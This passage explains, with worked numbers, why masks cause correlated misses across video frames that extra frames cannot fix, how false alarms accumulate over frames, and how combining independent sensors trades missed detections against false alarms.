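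A mask covers the same part of the face in every frame, so extra frames help much less. For example, if 100 people walk past in masks, a detector might miss the same 15 in every frame and have a 10% chance of missing each of the other 85 in each frame. It would then miss an average of 23.5 people in a single frame, and about 15 would still go undetected after five frames. If misses were independent between frames, a 23.5% miss rate per frame would leave fewer than one person in 1,000 undetected after five frames.

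False alarms can also build up across frames. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, five frames have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Requiring a detection in several frames lowers that chance but brings back some of the misses.

A second camera at another angle may capture what the first one can't, as the wrist cameras did for the simulated robots. Other kinds of sensor, such as thermal cameras or radar, use different evidence, so a pattern or colour that causes errors with an ordinary camera may not affect them. Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of people and give a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. If the system reports a person when either sensor detects one, it misses 1% of people and gives false alarms in about 4% of empty scenes. If it requires both sensors to detect the person, false alarms fall to 0.04%, but it misses 19% of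 people.
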